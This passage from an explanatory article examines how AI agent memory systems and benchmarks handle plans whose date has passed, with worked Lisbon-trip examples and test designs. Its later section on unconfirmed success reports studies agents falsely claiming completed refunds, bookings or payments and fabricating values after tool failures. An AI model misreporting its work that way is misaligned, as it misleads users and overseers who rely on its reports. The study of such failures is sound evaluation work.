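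A model wrote the scenarios, another checked them, and human experts reviewed and edited them. The researchers then buried the two remarks in up to 150,000 tokens of unrelated conversation. They asked three kinds of question about each scenario, which makes 1,200 in all. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an average of 55.2%:

| Kind of question | Example | Same fact | Knock-on change |
|---|---|---|---|
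| Direct | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| With a false premise | Since the user cycles every day, can you write a bike maintenance plan? | 30% | 14% |
| Indirect | Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | 71% | 55% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always detected a simple change when asked directly whether an old belief still held, but it usually accepted the old belief when the question presupposed it. An agent told "the user got back on the 17th, so pay the house-sitter up to that day" may likewise pay the wrong amount, even if it has the correct return date in its records.

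Other models did much worse. Qwen3.5-27B averaged 31.3% and GPT-5.4 averaged 15.7%. All of these models date from early 2026 or before, and the best models of late 2026 may do considerably better.

Some of the expected answers are also debatable. In one scenario, a user who has got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The expected conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user might be on holiday in Arizona, so marking the location as uncertain would be good reasoning. A broken leg heals, so a system should not delete the note about cycling, which may become true again within months.

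### Finding the new note is not enough

A memory system can fail on these questions because it doesn't retrieve the later remark, or because it retrieves it but doesn't act on it. Chao and colleagues examined this in LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems they tested. Running on GPT-4o-mini, LightMem averaged 17.8%, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4o-mini without a memory system. The other four scored below the plain model.

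LightMem retrieved the new evidence, a later remark, for 77.5% of the questions with a false premise, but it answered 99.0% of those wrongly. The old remark was the top search result 84.5% of the time and the new one 7.5% of the time, probably because the question repeated the old belief.

The problem started earlier, when LightMem stored the new remark. Its top three search results included the matching old note in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem classified only 3.3% of those old notes as needing changes. It therefore usually kept both notes, with nothing to show that the new one had replaced the old.

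Chao and colleagues built a prototype called CUPMEM that updates old notes when it stores a new remark. For each note the remark might affect, a language model decides whether to keep it active, mark it stale, replace it with a new value, or mark the current value as unknown. The system also checks notes about related facts, so a new address leads it to check notes about commuting. When CUPMEM answers a question, it treats only the active notes as current. If the current value is unknown, it does not use the old value or invent a new one.

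CUPMEM with GPT-4o-mini averaged 68.0%, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4o-mini alone. It rejected false premises in 78% of the same-fact scenarios and 75% of the knock-on ones, while GPT-4o-mini alone rejected none. On indirect questions it scored only 32% and 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro without a memory system. So deciding in advance which notes are current greatly helps a weak model reject false premises, but the model must still apply the current facts unprompted when nobody mentions them.

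The same team built the benchmark and the prototype, although they fixed CUPMEM's categories before the evaluation and designed them separately from the benchmark's. CUPMEM also reconsiders its notes only when a new conversation arrives, so it would re-examine the trip after a conversation about the fine, but not simply because 17 June had passed.

### Withdrawing what rested on the old belief

Correcting one record can leave others that depended on it uncorrected. In *PACMI*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that follows these dependencies, much as the truth maintenance systems in Step 5 do. In their example, an agent has noted that a hotel is available, claimed on that basis that it suits the trip, and decided to book it. The agent then learns that the hotel is sold out. PACMI marks the note as superseded, the claim as needing verification and the decision as historical only.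 It keeps the text of all three, and leaves unchanged a similar note that doesn't depend on the hotel.

The researchers wrote 100 cases, each with six old notes and one new piece of evidence, and asked three questions about each. The full system made 3 errors on the 300 questions, while the best competing system made 29. But the benefit came mostly from other parts of the design:

| Version | Result |
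|---|---|
| Full system | 3 errors in 300 questions |
| Without following dependencies | 11 errors in 300 questions |
| Without checking questions for outdated premises | 50 errors in the 100 questions with an outdated premise, against 3 for the full system |

The difference between 3 and 11 errors could be due to chance (p = 0.0574). When the system didn't follow dependencies, it failed to mark any of the affected notes, yet it still answered nearly every question correctly. Wang and colleagues suggest that the test was too small to show the benefit. The model saw up to five of the seven notes (six old and one new) at a time, and the new evidence was nearly always among them, so it could usually work out for itself which notes were out of date. An agent with thousands of notes might see a claim without the evidence that undermined it.

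People also supplied the links between notes, so the test doesn't show whether a system could find them in ordinary text. An agent that fills in the "rests on" field whenever it makes an assumption avoids part of this problem, because it records the link while it still knows the reason.

In the clearest result, a competing system that overwrote old notes answered 42% of questions about the past correctly, compared with 100% for PACMI. The Lisbon user might need to show in the appeal, for example, that they had originally planned to collect the car on 17 June. If the agent had overwritten the plan with "returned on 28 June", it could no longer help them show this.

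When evidence refutes a conclusion, the agent has to reopen the assumptions behind it as well as withdraw whatever was built on it. PACMI moves only from a replaced record to the records that rest on it. In the parking fine case, it would get from "the user collected the car on 17 June" to "the car is at home", but not to "the user returned on 17 June", which was the belief the agent most needed to question. The collection record depends on the return record, because the user could collect the car only after returning.

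## What current memory systems do with plans whose date has passed

The Lisbon records were corrected because a parking fine arrived and the agent then asked a question. Most plans pass without either, so much depends on how the memory system itself handles a plan whose date has passed. It can act when it writes the note, when a background process later rereads the notes, or when a model reads the note to answer the user. Products in 2026 differ in which of these moments they use, and in whether the answering model can still distinguish a plan from a report that the event happened.

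### ChatGPT: rewriting the plan as done

ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, wrote notes only during a conversation and usually needed a strong cue, such as a user asking it to remember a July trip to Singapore. Those notes tended to become outdated. In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that reviews past conversations and records what ChatGPT should remember. The version released in June 2026 also revises these memories as time passes, for example changing "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

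OpenAI's stated reason is that stale memories lead to bad advice about places. In its demonstration, a user who is back home asks for takeaway that is still open tonight. With a stale memory, ChatGPT assumes the user is in Singapore, where it is 5:19 on Sunday morning, and lists 24-hour McDonald's delivery first. With the new memory, it suggests restaurants near the user's home in California for Saturday evening.

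This is the restaurant question from Step 4, and assuming that the trip is over gives the better answer. But to recommend a restaurant, ChatGPT only needs to believe that the user is probably no longer in Singapore. The rewritten note also records that the trip took place in the month planned. "Planned a trip to Singapore for July 2026, now past" would have led to the same recommendations without assuming that the user went.

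The evidence for "went" depends on what else the user wrote. In one version of OpenAI's Singapore example, the user only mentions an upcoming trip. In the other, the user writes from Singapore to ask about dinner. If ChatGPT has the dinner message, the user has reported being there, and only the journey home is assumed. If it has only the plan, the whole trip is inferred from the date having passed. The same note would fit both cases, so a model reading it in September can't tell whether the user ever reported being in Singapore.

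The example is also only an illustration, because OpenAI published it before July 2026. It doesn't show what ChatGPT does when the user mentions a cancellation, or whether ChatGPT treats a plan to take up running the same way as a booked flight.

OpenAI tests whether memory stays current using prompts whose correct answers change as time passes, and it reports a substantial improvement. The test can't catch a system that assumes every past plan was carried out unless some of the plans in the test fell through. In one of OpenAI's examples, memory contains a note that the user is planning a birthday party for next Saturday. By Sunday, the note is out of date whether or not the party took place.

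Users can open a summary of what ChatGPT remembers and correct it. The user knows what happened, but has to check the summary before ChatGPT relies on a mistake in it.

### Mastra: keeping the plan and assuming when reading

Mastra, an open-source framework for building agents, leaves the plan in its notes and later adds the assumption that it was carried out. *Observational Memory* (Barnes, 2026) describes two background agents. The Observer turns older messages into short dated notes, which replace the messages in the model's input. The Reflector condenses the notes when they pile up. Both agents run when the text reaches a set length, not when a planned date passes.

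Mastra's published instructions for the Observer require it to work out dates when it writes a note. If a user says on 15 June that they will visit their parents at the weekend, the note reads "User will visit their parents this weekend", followed by 17–18 June in brackets. The Lisbon message would become a line written on 10 June saying that the user will return from Lisbon, with the date 17 June at the end.

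One of the instructions makes plans sound firmer than they are. For a user who is switching methods, it lists "User plans to use the new method" as a bad note and "User will use the new method (replacing the old approach)" as a better one. This is meant to stop the agent from following the old method, but if the user never switches, the note will still describe the old method as replaced.

Mastra also marks completed items with a green tick, which means the agent should not reopen them. User confirmation is the clearest reason to add a tick, but the Observer may also add one when a task with several steps reaches its goal, or when the assistant has fully answered a factual question and the user has moved on. It may not add one when the user says they will try something later or reacts ambiguously. These rules suit an agent's own work, such as a code fix that passes its tests. None of them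 allows a tick because a date has passed, so the return from Lisbon would stay in the log as something the user *will* do.

The occurrence default comes in when the answering model reads the log. *Mastra Observational Memory Research Report* (2026), an outsider's analysis of the source code, found that the software works out how long ago each date was and adds this to the text. If a note states an intention whose date has passed, the software also adds the words "likely already happened". The report paraphrases a further instruction, which tells the answering model to treat planned actions with past dates as completed. On 1 July, the model would therefore read something like this:

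> User will return from Lisbon. (meaning 17 June, 2 weeks ago, likely already happened)

This is close to Step 2's recommendation to separate what an agent records from what it may use. The stored line is still a plan, and each time it is read, the software adds a guess marked "likely". A model that reads the resulting line can infer that nobody has reported the return.

The weakness is that every plan gets the same wording. A return flight, a medical appointment and a resolution to start running all "likely already happened", although the last two plans are far less reliable (Step 2). If the model also follows the instruction to treat past plans as completed, the word "likely" has no effect. *Mastra Observational Memory Research Report* lists a similar criticism from programmers on the forum Hacker News, who worried that the system would assume people had done things merely because time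 had passed.

The guess can also end up back in the log. Mastra tells the Observer to use the assistant's more precise wording when the assistant "confirms or clarifies" what the user did. This is meant for vague verbs, as when "getting" a magazine turns out to mean subscribing to it. But if the agent writes "now that you're back from Lisbon" on 1 July, and the user, who only wants the spreadsheet formula, doesn't respond to the remark, an Observer that followed this rule loosely could record that the user is back. That note would look the same as one based on something the user had said. The rule in Step 5 that an agent's own words never count as a report would prevent this.

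By default, the notes belong to a single conversation thread, so an agent that gets the July message in a new thread has no notes about the Lisbon trip. An experimental option shares notes across a user's threads. Another option, described in Mastra's *Observational Memory* documentation, inserts a marker wherever at least ten minutes separate two messages. With it switched on, the conversation shows the three-week gap, and the Observer can mention it in its notes.

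Barnes reports a score of 94.87% with GPT-5 mini on LongMemEval, the test of long-term conversational memory that Hindsight also used, and 95.5% on its questions about time. Mastra measured these scores itself. According to Barnes, the time questions require working out relative dates, ordering events and using the latest state of a fact. An agent can do all of this perfectly without ever doubting that a plan was carried out.

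### Mem0: what decides "completed"

Mem0, the system that recorded a promotion from a remark about Alice in Step 5, introduced a feature called Temporal Reasoning in 2026. According to Mem0, when the system stores a memory, a separate model pass reads it along with the conversation it came from and that conversation's date. The pass records when the event takes place, how precise the event's date is, and whether the matter is ongoing or completed. It also labels the memory by type, such as plan, state, event, relationship, preference or absence.

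A model classifies an event as completed or not based on the conversation it is processing. On 10 June, it can at most label the Lisbon return a plan for 17 June. After that, the label changes only if new information comes in.

Memories of ongoing facts update well when new information arrives. Each has a *state key*, an identifier that links everything stored about the same changing fact for one person. When a new state replaces an old one, the system adds an end date to the old one and keeps it as history. In Mem0's example, Alice says she has accepted a job at Stripe and starts in two weeks, and later says she left after a year to start her own company. A search for where she works then returns her company, and the Stripe memory has an end date.

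Alice's second message also confirms that she started the job mentioned in her first, since she could not have left it after a year otherwise. If she had never mentioned Stripe again, the record would show an accepted offer and a start date long past. Neither the announcement nor Mem0's documentation, *Temporal Reasoning*, describes a step that runs when a plan's date passes.

The documentation's example of a future plan is a dentist appointment on 18 March 2025, and its sample code runs a search as if the date were 21 March. According to the documentation, a search for what the user did last week should find completed events and leave out upcoming appointments. The dentist appointment fits neither category, because its date is three days past and nobody has reported whether the patient went.

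Mem0 uses dates only to rank search results, which it returns in their usual form. A good match in meaning always outweighs a good match in time, because a strict filter would lose memories with vague or missing dates. The answering model therefore has to infer that something was a plan from the memory's wording, such as "Planning a trip to Tokyo". Step 5 showed that this wording is often lost in storage.

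One suggested use is finding out which medicines a patient is taking now, which no agent should get wrong. Mem0 explains that discontinued medicines have an end date and active ones don't, so a search puts the active ones first. Suppose a patient says on 1 June that they have started a ten-day course of antibiotics, and never mentions it again. If the model that stored this set no end date, the antibiotic still counts as active in July. If it set 10 June, the record shows a finished course, although the patient may have stopped after three days or the doctor may have extended it. Nobody reported that the patient was still taking the antibiotic in July or that they finished it on 10 June, and the end date, or lack of one, doesn't show this.

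According to Mem0's own tests, the feature raised accuracy from 86.1% to 90.2% on LoCoMo, another test of memory over long conversations, and from 90.4% to 94.8% on LongMemEval. The largest gain on LoCoMo was 6.7 points on temporal questions, while accuracy fell by 1.9 points on a small group of open-domain questions. Mem0 says questions about updated facts are the hardest for its design, because old facts stay in the store beside the new ones. Those questions are still easier than questions about a plan the user never mentions again, because the user has reported the change. Mem0 lists detecting stale facts among its next steps.

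### Zep and Graphiti: two clocks

Graphiti, the open-source software behind the memory product Zep, stores facts as links in a graph. It is *bitemporal*, meaning that it records when a fact held separately from when the system learned of it. Suppose the user had also written from Lisbon on 11 June, so the store contains "the user is in Lisbon". The table shows the state of that fact on 2 July in two cases.

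| | On 1 July the user wrote that they flew home on 28 June | The user wrote nothing about it |
|---|---|---|
| Held from | 11 June | 11 June |
| Held until | 28 June | blank |
| System learned of the start | 11 June | 11 June |
| System learned of the end | 1 July | blank |
| Counts as current on 2 July | no | yes |

If the system hears that the stay has ended, it correctly records 28 June as the end date and 1 July as the date it found out, and keeps both. If it hears nothing, the end date stays blank and the record shows the stay as ongoing. The database works like the event calculus in Step 1, where a fact holds until a listed event ends it. Models that read a blank end date tend to take the fact as still true, as Step 5 described.

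A designer could have the system record the end date in advance by treating "back on the 17th" as the end of the stay. Restaurant advice would then be right on most trips. But on this trip, the store would have listed the user as home for eleven days while they were ill in Lisbon.

Even so, an agent can use the two clocks to avoid mistaking that date for a report. If the system learned the 17 June end date on 10 June, the date can only be a forecast. If it learned the date on 18 June, somebody may have reported that the stay ended. Code can then apply the status rule from Step 5, as long as the store keeps both dates.

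The second clock also helps people explain mistakes. tianpan.co's *Your Agent's Memory Needs Two Clocks* (2026) takes an example from XTDB, a bitemporal database, in which investigators work with border-crossing records that arrive late and need correcting. They have to find out who they believed, as of day 3, was in the country on day 2, leaving out a correction that came on day 4. Similarly, an agent's action log shows that it drafted the house-sitter's payment on 1 July. To find out why, someone has to see the memory as it stood then, before the fine and the user's reply changed it. The current memory puts the return on 28 June, which makes the draft look careless, although it was a reasonable guess.

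Zep also derives "observations" from the graph, which are lasting patterns backed by evidence. Zep's *Steering observations* describes an experimental setting that lets a developer define up to ten types of observation. One example type is a "commitment", a promise or planned action. The developer can then search for commitments alone, which would be a convenient way to collect a user's open plans. But Zep updates observations as new evidence arrives, and the passing of a date isn't new evidence, so the developer would still have to write code to find overdue commitments.

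### Claude Code: a warning based on age

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, keeps notes in memory files. According to *staleness management*, a page in the documentation of a separate software project, Claude Code shows a warning on files older than a set number of days. The warning includes the file's age and a note that memories are "point-in-time observations, not live state". The page advises treating a memory as a starting point for investigation, and correcting the file as part of the task if the memory is wrong.

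This suits code, because the agent can quickly check the source file. It suits plans less well, because the agent can't open a file to see whether the user flew home. A warning based on age also has the weakness of the generic decay curves in Step 3, since a note written on 16 June about a flight on the 17th is out of date after two days. The same page's advice to trust stable claims more than volatile ones helps, but it doesn't take a plan's date into account.

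### Choosing a policy

The invented losses from Step 4 show how much the choice can matter. On 1 July the agent puts the probability that the user is home at 0.97, and it has two tasks, suggesting a restaurant and paying the house-sitter. An agent that takes "in Lisbon" at face value has a 0.97 chance of suggesting a restaurant in the wrong city, an expected loss of 9.7 on that task. An agent that reads "returned from Lisbon" has an expected loss of only 0.3 on the restaurant, but it has no reason to ask anything before it pays the house-sitter, and the payment adds an expected loss of 3.

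An agent that reads "passed, outcome unknown" makes the same guess about the restaurant, then asks before paying. Its total is 1.3 (0.3 plus 1 for the question), compared with 3.3 for the agent with the rewritten note. So OpenAI is right that leaving the note unchanged is the worst of these choices for someone who wants dinner, and rewriting it as done fixes that. The rewritten note causes problems later, on a task that needs more certainty than choosing a restaurant does.

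The difference would be larger for plans that people keep less often. If the plan were the medical check-up from Step 2, the agent with the rewritten note might ask about results that don't exist.

A developer could mark a plan's outcome as unknown without building a new kind of memory system. Mastra already has code that finds intentions whose date has passed. The developer could replace "likely already happened" with "date passed, no report", and get the likelihood from the answering model or a table of failure rates. Handling the unknown outcome takes more work, because the agent has to decide whether to assume an outcome, check or ask each time the plan matters.

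| Policy | What the answering model has on 1 July | Where it occurs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave as written | "The user will return on 17 June" | Mem0's and Graphiti's stores, and Mastra's stored log | The model has to notice by itself that the date has passed |
| Decay | The same note, ranked lower or missing | Fortunate Recall in Step 3, and a separate Mem0 feature | The agent forgets where the user planned to be next |
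| Rewrite as done | "The user returned in June" | ChatGPT, in OpenAI's example | A false note looks the same as a report |
| Mark as unknown | "The user planned to return on 17 June; nobody has reported whether they did" | CUPMEM in Step 6, but only after new evidence | The agent still needs a probability before it can act |
| Ask | The user's answer | Some of the models in Step 5, when a note was old | Too many questions, unless the agent asks only when a mistake would be costly |

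## How agents fail, and how to test for it

Users see an agent's replies but not which of these policies it follows. An observer can sort the wrong replies into four kinds. The examples below are invented replies on 1 July to the user who was due back from Lisbon on 17 June. In them, the user had also said they would run every morning from 18 June, and had reported nothing since.

| Failure | Example | Mistake behind it |
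|---|---|---|
| A past event treated as upcoming | "Remember to check in for your flight on the 17th" | The agent didn't apply today's date to the plan |
| A plan reported as done | "After two weeks of running, you're ready for 10 km" | It counted the plan as a report |
| A fact kept although the expected event would have ended it | Dinner suggestions in Lisbon | It carried "in Lisbon" past the planned return |
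| The agent's own unfinished or unconfirmed action reported as complete | "I've paid the house-sitter", while the payment still needs approval | It counted preparing the payment as making it |

A test has to score these failures separately, because fixing one can leave another in place or even cause it. An agent that notices that 17 June has passed will stop reminding the user to check in, but it may still recommend restaurants in Lisbon because it hasn't concluded that the user flew home. If its designer then tells it to treat past plans as completed, its restaurant recommendations will be right, but it will start congratulating users on runs they planned and never took.

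### Knowing the date and ignoring it

Su and colleagues used a method they call *session rekindling* to isolate the failure of treating past events as upcoming. A user returns to an old conversation after a long gap, and only the time has changed. Each conversation dates from 1 March 2026 and concerns a booking, such as a health check, a visa interview or a thesis defence. The agent's notes contain the booking, instructions for preparing, an unrelated invitation for another day, and the user's plan to rest tonight and carry on preparing tomorrow. The user then asks how to plan the evening, given what the agent already knows.

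The researchers set the clock to 15 days or 1 day before the event, or to 30 or 120 days after it. Beforehand, the agent should help the user prepare. Afterwards, it should drop the preparation and leave open whether the event took place. They collected 940 replies from five models and supplied the date in five ways:

| How the agent could learn the date | Days from the event | Replies collected | Replies after the event that treated it as upcoming |
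|---|---|---|---|
| By calling a clock tool | −1, +30, +120 | 210 | 73 of 124 (59%) |
| From the user's message | −1, +30, +120 | 210 | 32 of 132 (24%) |
| From a clock result already in the conversation | +30, +120 | 190 | 48 of 188 (26%) |
| From a note with both dates, saying whether the event's date had passed | +30, +120 | 190 | 0 of 189 |
| From a user who asked for advice as of a named date | −15, +30 | 140 | 0 of 69 |

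The last column leaves out replies that the automated judge couldn't classify. All the remaining replies from before the event correctly treated it as upcoming.

In a separate test with 70 direct questions, such as whether a given date was in the past, four of the five models got at least 69 right, so their errors don't come from an inability to handle dates. These four also called the clock mostly when it was needed, in 157 of 168 replies when the user's message left out the date and in 30 of 168 when the message included it. The fifth model, qwen3-vl-plus, called the clock once in 42 replies and identified only 1 of 14 past dates as past.

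Four of the models show their reasoning, so the researchers could compare it with the reply. They examined 346 replies sent after the event, all from cases where the model had the date. In 342 of these, the model wrote in its reasoning that the event's date had passed. Yet in 120 replies the model treated the event as upcoming, and in 116 of those it had just written that the event was over. In the case of the health check booked for 6 May, DeepSeek-V4-Flash noted on 5 June that the date was a month ago, then told the user to write down the details of the appointment, check the confirmation form and go to bed early.

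This contradiction appeared in 58 of 87 replies from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 53 of 88 from Qwen3.5-397B, but in only 5 of 87 from hy3 and none of 84 from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A designer may be able to avoid the problem by choosing another model. Testing whether a model gets the date right won't help with that choice, because all four nearly always did.

Su and colleagues suggest that models may read "tonight" and "tomorrow" in the old notes as referring to the new date, or may fall back on the only concrete plan they have when a user asks an open question. They didn't test either explanation. A longer gap didn't make this mistake less common. When the clock result was already in the conversation, 18 of 93 replies treated the event as upcoming after 30 days, and 30 of 93 after 120 days.

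Ordinary code can write the note, which removed the error for every model, including qwen3-vl-plus. When that model had to call the clock itself, it treated the event as upcoming in 25 of 26 replies.

These results come from synthetic conversations in Chinese, with one scenario for each of 14 kinds of event (19 in two conditions) and nearly always the same question. Automated judges scored the replies, although a second judge model agreed with the first on 366 of 379 replies about whether the event was upcoming. When the researchers repeated 48 tests, the label stayed the same in only 35, so one run is weak evidence about a single scenario. None of the five models is among the strongest of late 2026.

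### Replacing one assumption with another

With the note about the dates, no reply treated the event as upcoming, but 102 of the 189 (54%) contained words associated with completion. Su and colleagues counted these by matching vocabulary, so some may have been properly hedged, for example "if you've already had the check-up". The rest assumed the event had happened, though nobody had reported it. An agent that assumes a patient attended a check-up won't suggest rebooking if they missed it.

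The study's score for good advice doesn't catch this. The judge accepted a reply if it didn't prepare the user for a past event and gave suitable advice for the evening. It scored 88 replies that the model wrote after checking the clock. It rejected all 41 that treated the event as upcoming and accepted 41 of the other 47. The remaining six only asked which event the user meant and offered no help for the evening. The published criteria don't require a reply to leave the outcome open, so one that wrongly congratulated the user on getting through the health check could still pass.

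*TIME* (Das, 2026) introduced TIMEBench, a benchmark that rewards a model for assuming that a planned event took place. It has 77 short timestamped dialogues in seven categories. In one, the user writes at 6:53 pm that they are about to go into the 7 pm showing of a Spider-Man film and want no spoilers. At 12:59 am, they ask which of the three Spider-Men is the strongest. The model passes if it shows any awareness that the user has probably seen the film.

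That is a sensible use of the occurrence default, because the user was at the cinema minutes before the film began and a wrong guess would only spoil a plot. But the scoring instruction starts with the premise that the user has "likely seen the film" and ends with a rule to fail any model that doesn't notice that the user "has seen the movie". An agent that assumed every plan was carried out would get full marks on a benchmark made up of such cases.

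Another of the seven categories, Time Gap Awareness, tests whether a model treats an earlier situation as unchanged after a long silence. It is the category closest to the failure of keeping a fact too long. Ordinary Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters scored 0% to 5%, whether or not they reasoned first. After Das trained them to insert short stretches of reasoning wherever the timing of a message suggested that something might have changed, they scored 57% to 65%. Das developed the benchmark alongside the training method, so other tests might show a smaller gain.

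TIMEBench also gives credit for awareness that appears only in the model's reasoning. Under that rule, the reply about the 6 May health check might pass, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote in its reasoning that the date was a month ago. The user would still be preparing for an appointment that had already passed, so a test should score only what the user sees.

### Remembering to act, and when to stop

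An agent that leaves an outcome open has to come back to it at the right time. In the Lisbon case, before the house-sitter's payment went out, the agent had to settle whether the user was home. Psychologists call this *prospective memory*, which means remembering to carry out an intention later, while busy with something else.

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests this with a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, the agent picks an everyday activity and decides whether any of its tasks is due. Over the week, the menu it chooses from includes 81 real tasks and 74 decoys. The agent sees the clock, email and nine other sources of information only if it asks for them. During the week, 11 messages cancel, change or reschedule a task. The main score, F1, penalises both missed tasks and wrongly chosen ones, so an agent can't do well by choosing everything or nothing.

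The researchers ran eight models in eight setups. The models did best, averaging 65.1%, when they could switch on periodic reminders to check their sources. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% in that setup. In every setup, the models completed at most half of the tasks announced on an earlier day and at most 47.2% of those affected by a change. In one run, GPT-5.4 completed its current task but forgot another that it had learned about earlier in the week.

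More checking didn't reliably help. Automatic reminders every 30 simulated minutes led to 489 wrongly chosen tasks, compared with 178 for the optional reminders. In another setup, a coordinating agent with three helpers looked at hidden sources 1,661 times and averaged 45.2%, while a single agent looked 106 times and averaged 60.0%.

In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain part of the difficulty by separating three states of an intention. An intention is *pending* while the agent still means to act on it, *ready* when the present situation calls for action, and *issued* when the agent has acted. The house-sitter's payment is pending until the user approves it, then ready, and issued when the agent sends it.

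An agent that treats pending intentions as ready acts too early. Bei and colleagues describe a scheduled call to an insurance desk that the user later cancelled. Two memory systems found the stored intention when related messages arrived and proposed the call before it was due. One of them proposed it again after the cancellation. The researchers' own system, Pro-Memory, held the intention as pending, then dropped it after the cancellation.

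They also warn that issuing an action doesn't show that the user's goal has been achieved. Pro-Memory nevertheless removes a one-off intention from its list as soon as it issues the action. This helps prevent the agent from paying the house-sitter twice, but if the bank rejects the payment, nothing on the list will prompt the agent to check. The *confirmed* status from Step 5 would keep the payment under review until a receipt arrives. PM-Bench can't show whether this matters, because it counts a task as done when the agent chooses it.

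Pro-Memory averaged 73% on PM-Bench across five models, compared with 69% for the best competing system and 48% without a memory system. With two of the models, it received feedback from the scorer after each simulated day, which its competitors did not. In repeated runs with three models and no feedback, it led the strongest competitor by about 2 points on average.

### Success that nobody confirmed

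An agent that reports its own action as complete without checking can leave a false record. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked a button on a flight-booking website and told the user it could see the reservation details, although it hadn't taken the snapshot that would have shown them. It then added two flights to the user's calendar with the status "confirmed". Any agent that later reads the calendar will find what looks like good evidence of a booking.

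*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents claim success on tasks they have failed. It compared agents' closing messages with the final state of the database in tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. In one example, the agent says it has processed a $686 refund, but the database has no record of it. Of 9,876 conversations with eight families of models, 1,730 failed, and in 616 of those the agent claimed success. These false claims occurred in about 6% of all conversations, and in nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks. The share of failures in which the agent claimed success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason about why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

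In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check whether the problem was fixed, only 3% of failures ended with a false claim of success. Advani warns that one such domain isn't enough to show that the customer's ability to check explains the low rate.

A language model that reads the transcript is a poor judge of whether the agent succeeded. Advani tried five judge models with several prompts, using a score on which guessing gets 0.5 and perfect detection gets 1. None scored above 0.65, even with the full task description, because the judges took confident closing messages as signs of success. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. The judges in the session-rekindling study had an easier job, because they could tell from the reply alone whether it treated an appointment as upcoming.

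Much depends on whether the agent receives a clear sign of failure. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, made Gemini 2.5 Flash call a tool that always returned something unusable. They counted a reply as dishonest if the model gave a value that the tool's output didn't support, or invented a reason for not giving one. The table shows the results for 688 questions with a typical system prompt:

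| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| An error or a timeout | 0% |
| "OK", with the value redacted | 45% |
| "OK", with a corrupted value | 23% |
| "OK", with an outdated or unavailable value | 19% |
| "OK", with an empty result | 8% |

Overall, 14.1% of replies were dishonest. That fell to 0.9% when the researchers added one sentence requiring the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked. A designer could try the same with plans by requiring the model to write "outcome reported" or "no report" before it replies. Nobody in these studies tested that, but it might reduce the wording that implied completion when Su and colleagues gave models the note about the dates.

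Newer models can make the opposite mistake and report finished tasks as unfinished. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) had agents label the stage of their task in every message to a customer, and compared the labels with the state of the system. After the researchers removed some formatting around its labels, GPT-6 Astra was right every time while work was under way. But when the task was finished, it said so only 48% of the time, and otherwise named an earlier stage.

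In a separate scripted test with nine models, the agent lost a tool it needed, and the unfinished step was assigned to another system. The share of reports that falsely claimed completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. "Completed" may have meant only that the agent had nothing left to do itself, but a program that reads that word will stop the task. An agent that hands the house-sitter's payment to the user's bank could make the same mistake by reporting the payment as completed before the bank has sent it.

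An action can also succeed even though the agent receives an error or a timeout. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) deals with this problem. If the agent tries again, it may pay the house-sitter twice. The agent should check whether the action has already had its intended effect before repeating it.

### A test that separates the failures

The test below varies three things: whether the date has passed, whether anyone has reported the outcome, and how reliable the plan is. On 11 June the user writes from Lisbon that they will fly home on the 17th and run every morning from the 18th. By the ranking in Step 2, the flight is the reliable plan and the running is the unreliable one. The user then asks where they can eat tonight and, in a separate conversation, how far they should run tomorrow.

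| Date and news | Right answer about dinner | Right answer about running |
|---|---|---|
| 14 June, no news | Restaurants in Lisbon | A short first run, starting on the 18th as planned |
| 14 June, after the user wrote that they had flown home early and sprained an ankle | Restaurants near home | Don't run yet |
| 1 July, no news | Restaurants near home, with the assumption stated | A distance for each case, or a question about whether they've been running |
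| 1 July, after the user wrote that both plans went ahead | Restaurants near home, with no question | A distance that suits two weeks of training |
| 1 July, after the user wrote that they were ill in Lisbon until 5 July and hadn't started running | Restaurants in Lisbon | No run until they have recovered, then a short first one |

Only the third row, where the date has passed and nobody has reported anything, separates good agents from three crude ones:

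- An agent that goes by the last message and ignores the date gets eight of the ten answers right. On 1 July with no news, it suggests dinner in Lisbon and tells the user that their running starts on the 18th.
- An agent that assumes every past plan was carried out, unless it hears otherwise, gets nine. It fails only by treating the user as a trained runner.
- An agent that asks about every past plan without a report also gets nine. It fails only by asking a needless question before it suggests a restaurant.

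All three agents would get full marks without the third row, so a high average over the whole table means little. The test should report each row separately.

A benchmark that scores only recall doesn't test that row, even if its conversations include such a case. If it asks when the user first planned to fly home, the answer is 17 June in all five rows, so the question can't show whether the agent thinks the flight is upcoming, assumes it happened or knows that nobody has reported it. A benchmark that treats the last reported value as correct is worse, because in the third row it would reward a response about dinner in Lisbon.

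Other tests cover parts of the table. STALE always supplies a later remark that makes the old belief doubtful. TicToc varies the gap but scores whether the model calls a tool again. The session-rekindling study covers the third row, but its scoring doesn't distinguish reliable plans from unreliable ones.

When there is no news, the conversation should include an unrelated message of similar length, so that the model can't use length as a clue. The tester should run each case several times, because results can change between runs. The tester can also add a third request, to pay the house-sitter up to the day the user got home, to check whether the agent considers how serious a mistake would be. On 1 July with no news, the agent should ask before it pays.

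For the agent's own actions, the tester should vary what happened separately from what the tool returned:

| Was the house-sitter paid? | What the payment tool returned | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | A receipt | Report the payment |
| No | An error | Report the failure |
| No | "OK", but no receipt | Check the account, then report that the payment didn't go through |
| Yes | A timeout | Check the account, then report the payment without sending it again |

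To score these cases, the tester should check the agent's reply against the account and count the payments. Otherwise, an agent that pays the house-sitter twice and then truthfully reports having paid would pass.
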